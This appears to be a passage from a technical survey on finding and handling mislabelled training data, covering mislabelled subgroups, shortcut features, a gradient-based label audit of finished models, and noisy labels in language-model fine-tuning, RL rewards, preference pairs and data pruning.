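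A second method, DISC, which sets its selection criterion separately for each image, did the same to one of the two classes. According to the benchmark, this happens because the network fits wrong labels early, which lowers its confidence in the correct ones.

Average accuracy can stay high throughout, because the affected classes are small. A practitioner can see the failure by plotting how many examples of each class the method keeps at every epoch. If a class shrinks to almost nothing or the network stops predicting it, someone needs to check its labels by hand before deleting the rejected images.

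### Mislabelled subgroups

Errors can also dominate one part of a class while most of the class is labelled correctly. *Subclass-Dominant Label Noise* (Bai, Han and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Sphynx cats, which have no whiskers, so an inexperienced annotator might label most of them "dog". The paper calls a subclass dominated when its most common label is wrong. By the majority argument, a network should learn that wrong label first.

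One experiment divided the CIFAR-10 airplanes into flying and landed ones and labelled every landed airplane "automobile". Only 2.7% of the dataset's labels were wrong, far fewer than in most experiments with noisy labels. Even so, the network learned these errors at the start of training, so there was no point at which stopping early would have left it with the correct labels learned and the wrong ones not. A random check of 400 labels would turn up about 11 errors, and the dataset would look nearly clean.

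In a larger test, they grouped the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into 20 broad classes of five subclasses each, then relabelled some images from one subclass in each as the next broad class. Some whales, for example, were changed from "aquatic mammals" to "fish". Early stopping worked well when few labels in a subclass were wrong, but the number of errors the network learned rose rapidly once more than half were wrong, as expected from the majority argument. Errors were easier to detect in uniform classes such as trees and flowers than in varied ones such as insects. Mislabelled whales were also hard to detect because they look so much like fish.

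Bai and colleagues found real cases in Clothing1M. In one cluster of leather jackets, 313 images had a wrong label, usually one meaning "trench coat", and only 23 had the right one. Their selection by early stopping accepted the 313 mislabelled images and rejected the other 23. Deleting the rejected images would have raised the share of wrong labels in the cluster from 93% to 100%. They found similar clusters of sleep T-shirts labelled "underwear" and sleeveless down jackets labelled as singlets.

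To find such groups, Bai and colleagues train for much *longer* than early stopping would allow. By then the network has memorised the wrong labels, but its internal representations still place similar images together. Their method, NoiseCluster, works as follows:

1. Train well past the usual stopping point, for example to epoch 80, and save each image's representation from the layer before the output.
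2. Compress each representation to two numbers, so that the images form a map.
3. For each given label, find the dense clusters on the map. Treat the largest cluster as correctly labelled and the others as suspect.
4. Give each suspect cluster the label of the class whose images lie closest to it.

When 12% of all labels were wrong (60% of those in each affected subclass), the method raised test accuracy from 70.4% to 80.2%. When 20% were wrong, the affected subclasses had no correct labels left, and accuracy rose less, from 65.2% to 72.7%. Stopping anywhere between epochs 50 and 100 gave similar results, but at epoch 20 the representations were not yet good enough.

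The third step is risky on real data because a small, separate cluster may contain correctly labelled but unusual members of the class, such as Sphynx cats. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the method also struggles when the mislabelled images look much like the correctly labelled ones, since they then merge into one cluster.

A reviewer can use the map without assuming its classifications are correct. Looking at ten images from every cluster within each given label takes a few minutes per class, and the reviewer would easily notice ten landed airplanes labelled "automobile". Checking by cluster is also faster than checking images one at a time, because one decision can correct hundreds of labels.

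### Backgrounds and other shortcuts

Sometimes the mislabelled images in a cluster share only their appearance. Bai and colleagues also examined WebVision, a collection of pictures from the web. They looked at the images that DivideMix, a widely used method for noisy labels, had selected as correctly labelled. Most of the mislabelled images it had selected under "electric ray" were black and white, and those under "hen" seemed to share pink or white colours. The network had apparently learned to associate each label with a colour scheme.

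A feature that goes with a label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task is called a shortcut, or spurious feature. If a network relies on backgrounds to tell ships from airplanes, learning order depends on the background and no longer on whether the label is right:

| | Background fits the given label | Background fits the other class |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct label** | Ship at sea, labelled "ship": early | Airplane over the sea, labelled "airplane": late |
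| **Wrong label** | Airplane over the sea, labelled "ship": early | Ship at sea, labelled "airplane": late |

A list of late-learned examples would contain one correct and one wrong label from this table, and so would a list of early-learned ones.

Not every shortcut has this effect. In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) stacked pairs of small images vertically so that either half was enough to predict the label. They treated the lower half as the real task and the upper half as the shortcut. When the real task was to tell coats from dresses and the shortcut was a handwritten digit, which is easier, accuracy fell to 51%, about chance, once they blanked out the digit. When the shortcut was a photograph of an airplane or a car, which is harder, accuracy without it was 99%. With both halves visible, validation accuracy was above 99% in both cases, so it did not show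 which model relied on the shortcut.

Murali and colleagues found a more serious case in chest X-rays labelled for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors treat it with a chest drain, a tube that shows up on X-rays. A network trained on these images separated sick from healthy patients with an AUC of 0.94 when the sick patients had drains, but only 0.74 when they didn't. If a patient's lung had recovered but the drain was still in place, the network would probably learn a wrong label of "pneumothorax" early, because the label would fit the shortcut of using drains to detect the condition.

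The researchers detected the shortcut using prediction depth, since predictions based on easy features settle in the early layers. Diagnosing a collapsed lung is difficult even for radiologists, yet after one epoch the predictions for many X-rays had settled by layer 4 or layer 40 of a 121-layer network. A tool that highlights the pixels behind a prediction showed that these layers relied on drains and other irrelevant marks. On every dataset they tested, a peak in the number of predictions settling at early layers was visible within two epochs, while accuracy curves did not reveal the problem.

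An early peak shows that a feature is easy, but an easy feature can still be relevant. For example, a network's predictions for handwritten digits also settle within a few layers, because the digits are easy to recognise. Anyone using the method therefore needs some idea of how hard the task should be, and someone has to look at the highlighted pixels.

Longer training does not reliably undo a shortcut. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports that, in an experiment with coloured digits, the network learned the colour quickly at the start, and the shape of the digit became dominant only later. In such a case, the network's later predictions might differ from a wrong label that matches the colour, as Early Cutting requires. But *Complexity Matters* (2024) found that simpler or stronger shortcuts slow the learning of the real features, that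 the phases in which the network learns the shortcut and the real features can overlap, and that the network retains the shortcut even after fully learning the real features. There may then be no epoch at which the network is free of the shortcut but has not yet memorised the wrong labels.

Once someone knows the shortcut, they can rank the examples separately within each group that shares it. They would compare X-rays with drains only with one another, so the drain could no longer make a wrong label look trustworthy. This helps only if the network has also learned something about lungs. If it hasn't, the order within the group will be close to random, and a radiologist will have to check a random sample of the drain images labelled "pneumothorax", including those the network learned first.

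## Pretrained models, language models and models that have finished training

Most of the experiments so far trained a network from random weights for tens or hundreds of epochs. Many practitioners instead take a pretrained network, which has already learned from a large general dataset, and train it for a few more epochs on their own labels. This fine-tuning leaves less time to observe a learning order. Someone who receives a finished model may have no training record. The main training of a language model uses most texts only about once.

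### How quickly a pretrained image network fits wrong labels

A pretrained network already has features for ears, wheels and wings, so it needs little training to connect them with labels. Li and colleagues found that a fine-tuned network's disagreement with its labels almost vanished by epoch 40. They also tested three other rules on the same network, a small vision transformer called ViT-S. The table gives the share of 5,000 CIFAR-10N labels that each rule flags. These labels come from one annotator per image, and 16.5% of them are wrong.

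| A label is suspicious if | After 2 epochs | After 40 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| the network predicts another class | 17.7% | 0.1% |
| the image's features lie closer to another class | 17.3% | 0.9% |
| most of its ten nearest neighbours have another label | 17.6% | 3.1% |
| the label-swap audit, explained below, prefers another label | 17.4% | 11.8% |

After two epochs, all four rules come close to the true share. The plain loss at that point separated wrong from right labels with an AUC of 0.993, so the rules are unlikely to be reaching the right number by flagging the wrong images. Anyone who runs the training can therefore find most of these errors by using a model saved after two epochs.

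Auditing labels after two epochs does not suit every dataset. On Food-101, a set of food photographs with 40% symmetric noise added to the labels, the network predicted fewer than half of its training labels after two epochs. The audit flagged 53.5% of the labels because the network had not yet learned many of the correct ones.

In another experiment, ViT-S learned to recognise 1,000 species of plants and animals, with 40% of the labels wrong. When the wrong labels named random species, the network had fitted 0.2% of them after two epochs and 98.6% after ten. When they named a related species, it had fitted 22.6% after two epochs and 59.6% after five. A pretrained network can still learn wrong labels early when they name a similar class, so it is safer to save several early checkpoints (copies of the weights) than to rely on one.

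### Reading wrong labels from a finished model

The label-swap audit is for cases where nobody saved those checkpoints. It uses the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction and strength of the change that an example would make to each weight. Li and colleagues' idea is that a cat labelled "dog" still pushes on different weights from a real dog, even after the network has learned to call it a dog. The audit works as follows:

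1. For each image, compute the gradient g(y) of the loss on the given label y, for about three million weights in the last four blocks of the network.
2. Take absolute values and divide by their sum, q(y) = |g(y)| / Σ|g(y)|. The result, the *gradient allocation*, records which weights the example pushes on and in what proportions.
3. Average the allocations of all images with the same given label. This gives one average, μ_c, for each class c.
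4. Compute the margin m(y) = cos(q(y), μ_y) − max cos(q(y), μ_c) over all c ≠ y. The cosine is 1 when two allocations have the same proportions. The image itself does not count towards the average for its own label.
5. Find the other class a whose average is most similar to the image's allocation. Recompute the gradient as if a were the label, and flag the image if m(a) > m(y).

Suppose an image of a cat is labelled "dog". Its similarity is 0.60 to the average dog and 0.65 to the average cat, so its margin is −0.05. Changing the label to "cat" changes the similarities to 0.55 for dogs and 0.85 for cats, which raises the margin to 0.30. The audit therefore flags the image and proposes the label "cat".

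Dividing by the sum matters because the gradient contains a factor that vanishes as the network becomes confident. If f_c is the logit for class c and p_c its probability, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

∇ℓ = −(1 − p_y) (∇f_y − Σ r_c ∇f_c), with r_c = p_c / (1 − p_y),

where the sum covers all classes other than y. Suppose the probability of the given label rises from 0.50 to 0.98, and two other classes share the remainder in the ratio three to one both times. The factor 1 − p_y falls from 0.50 to 0.02, so the gradient becomes 25 times smaller if nothing else changes. The loss shrinks too, which is why a memorised wrong label looks like a right one. The allocation stays the same, because the factor appears in both the gradient and the sum.

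This algebra does not prove that the signal survives training, since the logits' own gradients also change. The experiments show that it survives only in some layers. When Li and colleagues used just the final classification layer, the average AUC fell from 0.957 after two epochs to 0.654 at the end of training. With the last four blocks, it was still 0.958 at the end. Li and colleagues suggest that fitting the labels changes the final features more than the earlier ones.

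The label-swap comparison, which compares results under two labels, helps most when a class contains many errors. When 58% of the examined CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, the class averages came mostly from mislabelled images. After two epochs, 4% of the images had a negative margin, but the label-swap comparison flagged 59%.

### Accuracy, and the errors the audit misses

The next table compares AUCs for ViT-S. TracIn estimates how strongly training on an example affects the loss on that same example, and adds up these estimates over five saved checkpoints. Confident learning here required training four more networks.

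| Labels | Audit of final model | Final loss | TracIn | Confident learning | Loss after 2 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, aggregate | 0.958 | 0.880 | 0.987 | 0.989 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10N, one annotator | 0.972 | 0.842 | 0.985 | 0.991 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10N, worst | 0.965 | 0.757 | 0.934 | 0.967 | 0.980 |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 60% | 0.995 | 0.757 | 0.842 | 0.984 | 0.992 |
| CIFAR-100N | 0.912 | 0.799 | 0.920 | 0.925 | 0.932 |
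| CIFAR-100, 40% moved to a similar class | 0.935 | 0.590 | 0.709 | 0.691 | not given |

The audit beats the final loss in every row, and in the last row it beats every other method by a wide margin. But TracIn and confident learning do better on the two milder sets of human labels, and the loss after two epochs beats the audit in four of the five rows that include it. The audit is a good choice for a model that comes without a record of its training, but such records are still worth keeping.

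The audit's flags are usually correct. With one annotator per image, about 825 of the 5,000 labels were wrong. The audit flagged about 590 labels, and roughly 564 of those were wrong, so it missed about 261 errors. Over 11 noisy settings, 94% of its flags were correct on average, compared with 85% for confident learning. Because missed errors outnumber false flags, the share of labels it flags is usually a lower bound on the noise rate. A company could therefore reject a batch of labels because the audit flags 12% of them, but a flag rate of only 2% is not enough reason to accept a batch.

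The audit is more likely to miss errors between similar classes. On CIFAR-100N, 35% of the wrong labels name a class from the same broad group as the true one, such as another kind of tree. The audit found 28% of these errors and 54% of the others. Among the 1,000 species, it found 97% of the random errors but 49% of those that named a related species.

The audit takes 14 seconds for 5,000 images with ViT-S, compared with about 23 minutes for confident learning. It also works when the owner of the images cannot share them. The owner computes 2K + 4 numbers per image for K classes, which is 24 for CIFAR-10, and sends only these numbers and a few totals per class.

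### Language models fine-tuned on wrong labels

The audit is much weaker on text. Over nine combinations of language model and dataset, Li and colleagues measured an average AUC of 0.723 for the audit, compared with 0.564 for the final loss and 0.760 for TracIn. When they fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on news articles, 37% of which had been mislabelled by people, the audit found only about 14% of the errors. A record made during training is therefore more useful for text.

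How long that record stays useful depends on the kind of label error. *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models* (2021) found that BERT, an early pretrained language model, learned general patterns quickly and then went through a long settling phase before it memorised wrong labels. A pretrained image network in the same study began memorising at once. *NoiseBench* (2024) tested real errors from crowd workers, automatic labelling and language models, in a task where the model marks names of people and places. The model memorised these real errors immediately and simulated ones only later. The long settling phase may therefore be missing in the datasets that need cleaning.

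A language model can memorise errors in its training data and still solve new problems correctly. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), models trained on sums that included errors such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. They first gave the correct answers even to the mislabelled sums, then memorised the wrong answers. By the end of training, they reproduced nearly all the wrong answers and still solved nearly all new sums correctly. High test accuracy therefore does not show that a model's training labels were right.

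*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compared different kinds of error by fine-tuning three language models on data in which 20% to 40% of the examples had a wrong answer, typing errors or grammatical errors. These are the results at 40%.

| Task and model | Clean data | Wrong answers | Typing errors | Grammatical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of reviews, GPT-2 | 91.3 | 75.5 | 90.9 | 91.4 |
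| Sentiment of reviews, Qwen2 | 94.4 | 57.7 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
| Sentiment of reviews, Llama-2 | 94.1 | 85.1 | 94.1 | 93.8 |
| Questions about a passage, GPT-2 | 35.5 | 31.6 | 44.0 | 35.7 |
| Questions about a passage, Qwen2 | 68.0 | 49.7 | 69.6 | 70.6 |
| Questions about a passage, Llama-2 | 85.7 | 73.9 | 83.7 | 86.5 |

The values are accuracy for sentiment and F1 scores for questions. Wrong answers clearly do the most harm, so it makes sense to check them before spelling. The comparison is uneven, though, because a wrong answer replaces the whole target, while the typing errors changed about a tenth of the words in an input. The size of each effect is also uncertain, since Llama-2 scored 52.2 on questions with 30% wrong answers but 73.9 with 40%, and its sentiment accuracy was higher with 30% wrong labels than with clean data.

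### Separating losses in code models

Whether the loss separates good examples from bad ones depends on the model. In *MANTRA*, Zhao, Fard and Wu (2025) corrupted 5%, 10% or 15% of the training examples for two programming tasks, then fine-tuned five models on them. The tasks were summarising code in words and classifying the purpose of a change to a program.

For CodeBERT, the smallest model, the average loss at 5% noise was 4.86 on clean summaries and 5.36 on corrupted ones after one epoch. After ten epochs, the averages were 2.05 and 4.00. The losses also formed two visible groups for CodeT5+ and the larger CodeLlama, but for StarCoder2 and Qwen2.5-Coder they overlapped too much to show two clear peaks.

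This overlap may not show in averages. On the classification task, StarCoder2's average loss on corrupted examples rose sharply between epochs two and five before falling, which is consistent with the early stage in which a network learns the majority pattern and its predictions disagree with the wrong labels. Even when the average rises, any cut-off would still put many individual examples in the wrong group.

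Zhao and colleagues fitted a mixture of bell curves to the losses and dropped the suspected examples after three epochs for summarization and five for classification. The next table gives the summaries' BLEU scores, which measure how many word sequences a summary shares with a reference.

| Model | No added noise: ordinary | No added noise: with dropping | 15% noise: ordinary | 15% noise: with dropping |
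|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 18.2 | 18.3 | 17.7 | 18.1 |
| CodeT5+ | 17.7 | 17.5 | 16.9 | 17.8 |
| CodeLlama | 14.8 | 12.4 | 11.5 | 11.2 |
| StarCoder2 | 14.7 | 14.5 | 13.6 | 14.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 10.9 | 12.0 | 2.7 | 9.5 |

Dropping examples helped Qwen2.5-Coder recover, although its losses were among the hardest to separate. It made CodeLlama worse at every noise level, which contradicts the paper's statement that all models improved on both tasks. The corrupted summaries were also random words, and a fluent summary of the wrong function would be much harder to spot. For classification, dropping examples raised every model's F1 score by 0.1 to 9.6 points at 15% noise, but at 5% noise it lowered StarCoder2's from 70.3% to 63.2%. That task had only 700 training and 88 test examples, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

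### Wrong answers as rewards

Language models also learn to reason through reinforcement learning on problems with known answers. The model writes several solutions, and a program gives each a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the given one and 0 if it doesn't. A common method, GRPO, then computes the *advantage* of each solution:

A = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

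Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose the correct answer is 12 but the given answer is 7, and two of eight solutions end in 7. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Those two solutions get an advantage of 1.73, and the other six, including any that reach 12, get −0.58. If no solution ends in 7, all eight rewards are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

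*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls these two kinds of wrong label active and inactive. In ordinary classification every wrong label changes the weights, but here only those that match mistakes the model already makes do so, and those are the plausible ones.

Researchers trained a model with four billion weights on problems, half of which had been given wrong answers, and took the model's most frequent answer to each problem as its prediction. At first, the share of truly correct predictions rose at a similar rate for problems with right and wrong given answers. Later, the share was lower for the wrongly labelled problems. To use the early period, their method replaces a given answer with the model's most frequent one if that answer has become more frequent over the epochs and has been the most frequent for most of the training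 so far.

With 800 problems and half the labels wrong but inactive, the average score on six mathematics tests rose from 36.1% to 44.9%. With a tenth of the labels wrong, it rose only from 44.5% to 44.9%. The supporting theorem assumes that the correct answer starts out more likely than the wrong label. If a common misconception makes the wrong answer more likely at the start, that answer may become steadily more frequent, and the rule would then accept it.

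Better general-purpose algorithms do not seem to solve the problem of wrong answers in the training data. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested five refinements of GRPO with half the answers wrong, and none did noticeably better than GRPO. On a difficult mathematics test, accuracy began to collapse after 400 steps of training on this noisy data, while the model trained on clean data kept improving.

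### Why single-pass training has no learning time

During pretraining, the next token in the text serves as the given label. If one document comes up at step 4,000 and another at step 40,000, the training program computes one loss for each, just before the model learns from it. The earlier document probably has the higher loss, mainly because the model was worse at the time. Neither document comes up again, so no one can tell when the model first fitted it or whether it later forgot it. It is also less clear what counts as a wrong label, because many words can follow "She bought a".

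One substitute is to save checkpoints and run the same text through each. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2023) measures a token's loss at many steps. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the token. The token's *age of acquisition* is the logarithm of the step at which its loss has fallen halfway from the level of random guessing to its minimum. With 50,000 possible tokens, random guessing gives a loss of 10.8. If the minimum is 2.8, the age of acquisition is the logarithm of the step at which the loss reaches 6.8.

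This measures when the model became able to predict the token, which may have little to do with training on that text. Wang and colleagues found that the loss on individual tokens can drop suddenly, and the million curves they published show these drops at widely different stages of training. A high loss at one checkpoint may therefore mean only that the model has not yet learned the relevant pattern.

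Learning order can also be measured for skills. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) recorded when models from four families first passed a fixed accuracy on 91 simple tasks. Copying came first, and multi-step arithmetic was among the last. The average rank correlation between the models' task orders was 0.81 over 45 pairs of models. This agreement disappeared when they used a set fraction of each model's own best accuracy as the threshold. The order of tasks also does not reveal which training documents contain errors.

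### Comparing a token's loss with a reference

A loss can be high because a token is hard, because it is noise or because the model has not learned it yet. *ssToken* (2025) describes an earlier method, RHO-1, that sorts tokens by whether their loss stays high, stays low, rises or falls as training continues. To choose tokens worth training on, it computes

excess loss = loss under the current model − loss under a reference model,

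where the reference model has had extra training on high-quality text. Suppose a technical term has losses of 6.0 and 2.0, and a random string has losses of 9.0 and 8.8. The term's excess loss is 4.0 and the string's is 0.2, so the method trains on the term, although the string has the higher loss.

*The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (2025) describes a related score, learnability, which is the fall in an example's loss between the start and end of training on the full dataset. This excludes noise that the model never learns. But if the model trains long enough to memorise a wrong answer, the loss on that example also falls, and it gets a high score. Using a reference model trained on separate, clean data, instead of the model at the end of training, avoids this.

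Even a perfect measurement of a token's loss misses part of the damage a wrong word does, because the word is first a target to predict and then part of the context for predicting later words. *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) replaced some words with random ones and others with plausible ones. Under a clean model, the average loss was 17.4 for the random words, 6.6 for the plausible ones and 4.0 for the originals. Both kinds of replacement did similar damage in ordinary training, although the plausible words did less when they served only as targets. A filter based on loss would remove the random words but leave most of the plausible ones.

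A falling loss does not show that a model has retained the facts in its training text. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), pretrained models continued training on texts containing new facts. They learned some of these facts and then overwrote many of them, while the loss kept falling. The checkpoint with the lowest loss was rarely the one with the most reliable knowledge.

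### Small models as stand-ins

A small model can make several passes over a dataset when doing the same with a large model would take too much compute. *SmallToLarge (S2L)* (2024) fine-tunes a small model, records each example's loss over time, groups examples with similar curves and picks evenly from the groups to train a larger model. Two different small models, with 124 and 160 million weights, gave comparable results. S2L aims to choose a varied subset, so its experiments do not test how well the curves identify errors.

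Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested how well small models stand in for large ones. They trained models of several sizes on ten different text collections and checked whether the collections that gave a small model a low loss also gave a low loss to a model with 760 million weights. The correlation was generally high even for a model that used 175 times less computation. For one that used 370 times less, it was poor on two of six test sets, both made up of questions and answers. Agreement on individual test examples also varied, and was much better for completing everyday descriptions than for answering questions about a passage. A small model is therefore likely to be less useful for finding individual errors than for choosing between whole collections.

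More recent work tries to make the small model resemble the large one. *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) built a model with 1.5 billion weights directly from a four-billion-weight target. Data selected by the smaller model led to better results than data selected by an independently trained model with 1.7 billion weights. Larger models still have an advantage. *When Less is More* (2023) removed pretraining text according to how well a reference model predicted it, and a model with 52 billion weights produced a more useful ranking than one with 124 million.

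### Preference pairs

Training on preferences uses two responses to the same prompt and a label that records which one an annotator preferred. A wrong label is one that swaps the two. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), compares the model π with its state π₀ before this training:

d = β [ln(π(preferred)/π₀(preferred)) − ln(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected))].

The loss, −ln(1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ)), is small when the margin d is large. With β = 0.01, if training raises the log-probability of the preferred response by 10 and lowers that of the rejected response by 35, d is 0.45.

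In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) define a pair's *learned step* as the step after which d stays above 0.4. They measured it on pairs outside the training set, so the model could not have memorised the labels. The order in which 300 test pairs were learned was consistent across 40 runs with four models and different training samples. Computing the learned step requires testing the model after every update, so they also tried a score that takes less compute, which is the loss on one half of the data after training on the other half. The average scores correlated with the average learned steps at 0.92 to 0.93.

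Pairs with a high loss made the trained models worse. To test whether wrong labels were the cause, Gao and colleagues swapped the labels of the hardest 40% and saw no improvement. This suggests that most of those labels were right, but many could still have been wrong. If a quarter were wrong, swapping all of them would have corrected that quarter and spoiled the rest. The test also used a small, high-quality dataset rather than the larger one in which earlier work had found mislabelled pairs. Larger models could use more of the difficult pairs. The best share of the data to train on was 64% for a model with three billion weights and 81% for one with 14 billion, which supports their view that many of these pairs are hard rather than mislabelled.

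Researchers disagree about what to do with such pairs. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) keeps the pairs with the smallest margins, on the grounds that they are the most informative. If the margins are signed, the smallest include negative ones, where the model favours the rejected response and swapped labels are most likely. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) found that difficult pairs slow training and weaken its results, but argues for handling them differently instead of discarding them.

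*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data. One trains eight reward models (models that score responses) on the dataset itself and treats the pairs with the lowest average margin as mislabelled. Another checks each label using votes from six publicly available reward models. The table gives the average score that a separate reward model gave the final language model's responses.

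| Dataset | No cleaning | Low margin: remove | Low margin: swap | Majority vote: remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 6.33 | 5.25 | 7.29 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 3.89 | 4.11 | 4.25 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 6.48 | 6.13 | 8.48 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.53 | 5.21 | 6.83 |

Removing low-margin pairs helped slightly on three datasets and hurt on the fourth, even though Yeh and Li reported the best of four removal rates. Voting did better on all four datasets. One likely reason is that the outside models had not trained on the labels they judged, while the eight reward models had. But the judge was also a reward model and may share some preferences with the voters. None of the datasets has verified labels, so the scores measure how cleaning affected the final model, not what share of the swapped pairs either method found.

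## Removing, correcting, reweighting or keeping the examples found

Yeh and Li treated the same suspicious preference pairs in two ways and got different results, so finding suspicious examples is not enough to decide how to handle them. A person can review them, or a program can remove them, replace their labels, give them less weight in training or keep them without labels. They can also be left unchanged.

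### A list of 1,000 suspects

Suppose 1,000 of a dataset's 50,000 labels are wrong. A score flags 1,000 examples, of which 700 are mislabelled and 300 are hard but correctly labelled. The other 300 mislabelled examples are not flagged, so their labels stay wrong whatever is done with the flagged ones.

| Treatment of the 1,000 suspects | Labelled examples | Wrong labels | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
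| Leave them alone | 50,000 | 1,000 | 2.0% |
| Remove them | 49,000 | 300 | 0.6% |
| Replace each label with the network's preferred class | 50,000 | 670 | 1.3% |
| Review by a person who makes no mistakes | 50,000 | 300 | 0.6% |
| Review by a person who gets 5% wrong | 50,000 | 350 | 0.7% |

Removal and review lead to almost the same share of wrong labels, but a perfect review leaves 1,000 more correctly labelled examples, including 300 hard ones that may have few others like them. At 20 seconds per image, the review takes about five and a half hours, which is cheap for photographs of cats but not for scans that only a radiologist can read.

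In the row for automatic relabelling, the network is assumed to predict the true class for 90% of the mislabelled examples. Relabelling then corrects 630 labels and leaves 70 wrong. But the network also predicts a different class from the label for the 300 hard examples, so relabelling replaces 300 correct labels with wrong ones. At this success rate, relabelling reduces the number of errors only if more than about 53% of the flagged labels are wrong.

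*Robust Data Pruning under Label Noise via Maximizing Re-labeling Accuracy* (2023) proposes choosing training examples to make automatic label corrections more accurate. The method first selects examples on which the network is confident, then adds similar ones on which it is less confident, so that each doubtful example has reliable neighbours to help correct its label.

Keeping the suspect images but discarding their labels avoids training on the 700 wrong labels. The noisy-label method DivideMix treats high-loss examples this way. The network can still learn from an unlabelled image, for instance by being trained to give the same prediction for two crops of it. However, this also discards the correct labels of the 300 hard examples, and the network's own predictions for them are likely to be wrong.

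Giving suspect examples lower weights is a compromise between removing and keeping them. If each suspect counts one fifth as much as an ordinary example, the 700 with wrong labels count as much as 140 ordinary examples, and the 300 with correct labels count as much as 60. This avoids a final decision about any example, but it also reduces the influence of the hard examples on training.

### Experiments that kept the hard examples

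Several well-known experiments suggest that suspect examples do more good than harm, although all these treatments assume the opposite. Toneva and colleagues removed the CIFAR-10 images that a network forgot least often and retrained an 18-layer network from scratch on the rest. Removing 30% left test accuracy about the same, and removing 35% lowered it by less than 0.2 percentage points. Accuracy fell quickly when they removed images at random.

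Researchers could remove 80% of a training set of handwritten digits without losing accuracy, and 50% when the pixels were scrambled. Both figures are lower than the share of digits the network never forgot, so some easy examples are still needed, especially once most similar ones are gone.

Another of their experiments helps explain why so many easy examples can be removed. They trained a network alternately on 5,000 images that it had never forgotten and 5,000 that it had forgotten at least once. Training on the second group hardly affected its accuracy on the first, but training on the first group made it forget much of the second. The harder images evidently contain most of what the network needs to classify the easy ones.

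Hard examples help only up to a point, though. When Toneva and colleagues removed one block of 5,000 images at a time, accuracy generally fell further the more often the network had forgotten the images in the block. The trend reversed for the most forgotten images, whose removal lowered accuracy less. The researchers suspect that some of these images are outliers or have wrong labels.

Swayamdipta and colleagues found a similar advantage for difficult text. They trained a language model on a third of each dataset, using either the examples with the most variable probabilities (ambiguous) or those with the lowest mean confidence (hard-to-learn). They tested it on examples from the same source and from other sources. For WinoGrande, a collection of pronoun puzzles, the outside test was another such collection. For QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question, the outside test added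 misleading sentences.

| Training data | WinoGrande, same source | WinoGrande, outside | SNLI, same source | SNLI, outside | QNLI, same source | QNLI, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 79.7% | 86.0% | 92.0% | 61.8% | 93.7% | 81.7% |
| Random third | 73.3% | 85.6% | 91.3% | 60.4% | 92.7% | 78.3% |
| Hard-to-learn third | 77.9% | 87.2% | 91.8% | 62.0% | 93.3% | 83.3% |
| Ambiguous third | 78.7% | 87.6% | 92.2% | 63.5% | 93.8% | 83.9% |

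Models trained on the ambiguous third scored 1.6 to 2.2 points higher than models trained on the full dataset on all three outside tests, and roughly the same on the ordinary tests except on WinoGrande. Models trained on the easiest third of WinoGrande did worse than those trained on a random third, scoring about 70% on the ordinary test and 84% on the outside one.

Many wrong labels end up in the hard-to-learn third, but they seem to be a small share of it, which may explain why it still worked so well. A third of SNLI is about 183,000 sentence pairs, and the researchers' detector flagged only about 15,000 pairs as mislabelled in the whole dataset. Even if all of those were in the hard-to-learn third, they would make up about 8% of it.

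A model may also learn nothing if it trains only on difficult examples. With the most ambiguous 25% of WinoGrande, the model still did well, but with 17% or less it did no better than guessing, even after several restarts. Models trained on random subsets did not fail until the subsets shrank to 1% of the data. When Swayamdipta and colleagues replaced a tenth of the ambiguous 17% with easy examples, the model learned again and did better on the ordinary test than a model trained on a random subset. Replacing too many examples lowered accuracy.

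### Pruning after a few epochs

Both experiments needed a full training run to choose the examples, so they saved time only on later runs. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, tried to choose them much earlier. Their EL2N score is the average length of the error vector over several networks:

EL2N = average of √[Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ)²],

where pₖ is the probability of class k and yₖ is 1 for the given label and 0 for the rest. For probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, the length is 0.43 if the first class is the given label and 1.14 if it is the third.

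Paul and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring half of CIFAR-10 without losing accuracy, using scores from ten networks after 20 epochs. When they removed the lowest-scoring quarter of CIFAR-100, they lost at most about one point of accuracy. Scores from a single network worked less well.

They also proposed a score called GraNd, the average length of the gradient of the loss. The original paper reported that this score could be used to pick useful examples before any training, from networks with random weights. Kirsch (2023), in *Does 'Deep Learning on a Data Diet' reproduce?*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments with both the original code and a new program. EL2N worked as reported, as did GraNd computed after some training, but GraNd computed before training was no better than removing images at random.

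A simple case shows what the untrained score measures. For a linear classifier, the length of the gradient is

‖gradient‖ = ‖p − y‖ × ‖x‖,

where x is the list of pixel values. Before training, the error p − y has about the same length for every image, so the ranking depends mostly on how large the pixel values are. Kirsch found a strong correlation between the two in real networks as well.

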